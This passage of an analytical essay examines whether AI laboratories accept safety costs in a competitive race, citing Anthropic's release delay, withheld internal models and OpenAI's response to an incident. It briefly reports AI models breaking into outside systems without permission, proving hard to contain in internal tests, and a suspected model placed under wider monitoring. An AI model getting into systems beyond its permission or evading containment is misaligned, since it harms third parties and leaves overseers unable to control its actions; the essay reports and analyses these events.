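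The same day, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to build protections against hacking. Amodei said he might extend the delay if safety and security had not progressed enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is twice the visible lead between top laboratories, and nothing in the reports suggests that a rival had promised to wait too.

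### Models that stay inside the laboratory

How much Anthropic sacrificed depends on what it stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says the company paused the "general release" of new advanced models. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but it can still use the model to write code, run experiments and help train the next one.

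A week before the announcement, Axios had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release their strongest models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

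Holding back a model is a real tax in a race for customers, but in a race to a decisive advantage it may be almost no tax and can even help the leader. Rivals can't train their own systems on the withheld model's answers, and they learn less about how far ahead the leader is. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a six-week delay in release adds six weeks to the lag before others see a new model, and a longer lag lowers the tax that mutual restraint can support. A laboratory could undo this harm by telling its rivals or an embedded evaluator what it has.

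This reading has a limit, because sales fund the compute that the race requires. A company that keeps its best work off the market for long will find it harder to buy that compute and may lose customers to a competitor. Six weeks is probably too short for that to matter much, so OpenAI's pause in training, though shorter, is stronger evidence that a laboratory will give up speed for safety.

Unreleased models also make every lead in this section uncertain. The three-week and three-month leads compare only released products. If a company has an internal model half a year better than any released model, its true lead may be much longer than its public one, and it could accept a far larger alignment tax than its public lead would allow. The company could also misjudge its true lead, since it knows as little about its rivals' unreleased models as they know about its own.

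### Why the companies paid

Laboratories may have reasons other than fear of catastrophe to bear any of these costs. A safety measure that customers, courts or investors reward isn't a net tax, so its survival is no evidence that developers in a winner-take-all race will accept one.

OpenAI's measures came after its model had attacked another company. Any business in that position would have to secure its systems, whatever it thought about superintelligence. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed a testing incident. The threat of lawsuits and lost customers gives all three companies a commercial reason to improve containment.

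A public incident can also influence developers by changing their beliefs. In the race models, a developer that learns its AI is more dangerous than it thought should accept a larger tax, and both Amodei and OpenAI describe the attack as new evidence. But new information may not have been the main cause for OpenAI. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, its executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, OpenAI already had some of the information, and the change was that outsiders could now see the problem. The suspicion about Astra suggests that new information did matter, because it came from OpenAI's own assessment, and OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools.

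Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by a single incident. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's share price jumped on the news. Shareholders who expected the delay to make the company lose the race would have sold. Investors may have thought the delay made an expensive accident less likely, or taken it as a sign that the next model was very strong. We can't tell which from one day's price, but investors evidently didn't see six weeks as a serious tax. Nolan also writes that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, so its reputation with them was at stake.

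According to Amodei, that reputation helps Anthropic recruit. Many recruits choose the company for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He believes this produces a "race to the top", and that customers and the press sometimes exert a similar pull. If he is right, the talent that some safety measures attract makes up for the resources they use. But a practice attracts recruits only if they can see it. They can see outside evaluators and published policies but not the share of compute spent on alignment, so this mechanism should favour visible measures over equally useful hidden ones.

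AI companies' statements about share offerings are a poor guide to how seriously they take safety. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list risks in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its public listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not mean giving up the money it needed to continue.

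The best evidence of a laboratory's conviction would be a sacrifice it made before any incident, with no law or customer requiring it, and while a rival stood to gain. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead "at many points". In the clearest known case, Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held Claude back, by its own account to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI then took the market for chatbots, though Anthropic still became a leading company. But in 2022 Anthropic was small and had little compute to serve the public, and few people thought that the first popular chatbot would win everything.
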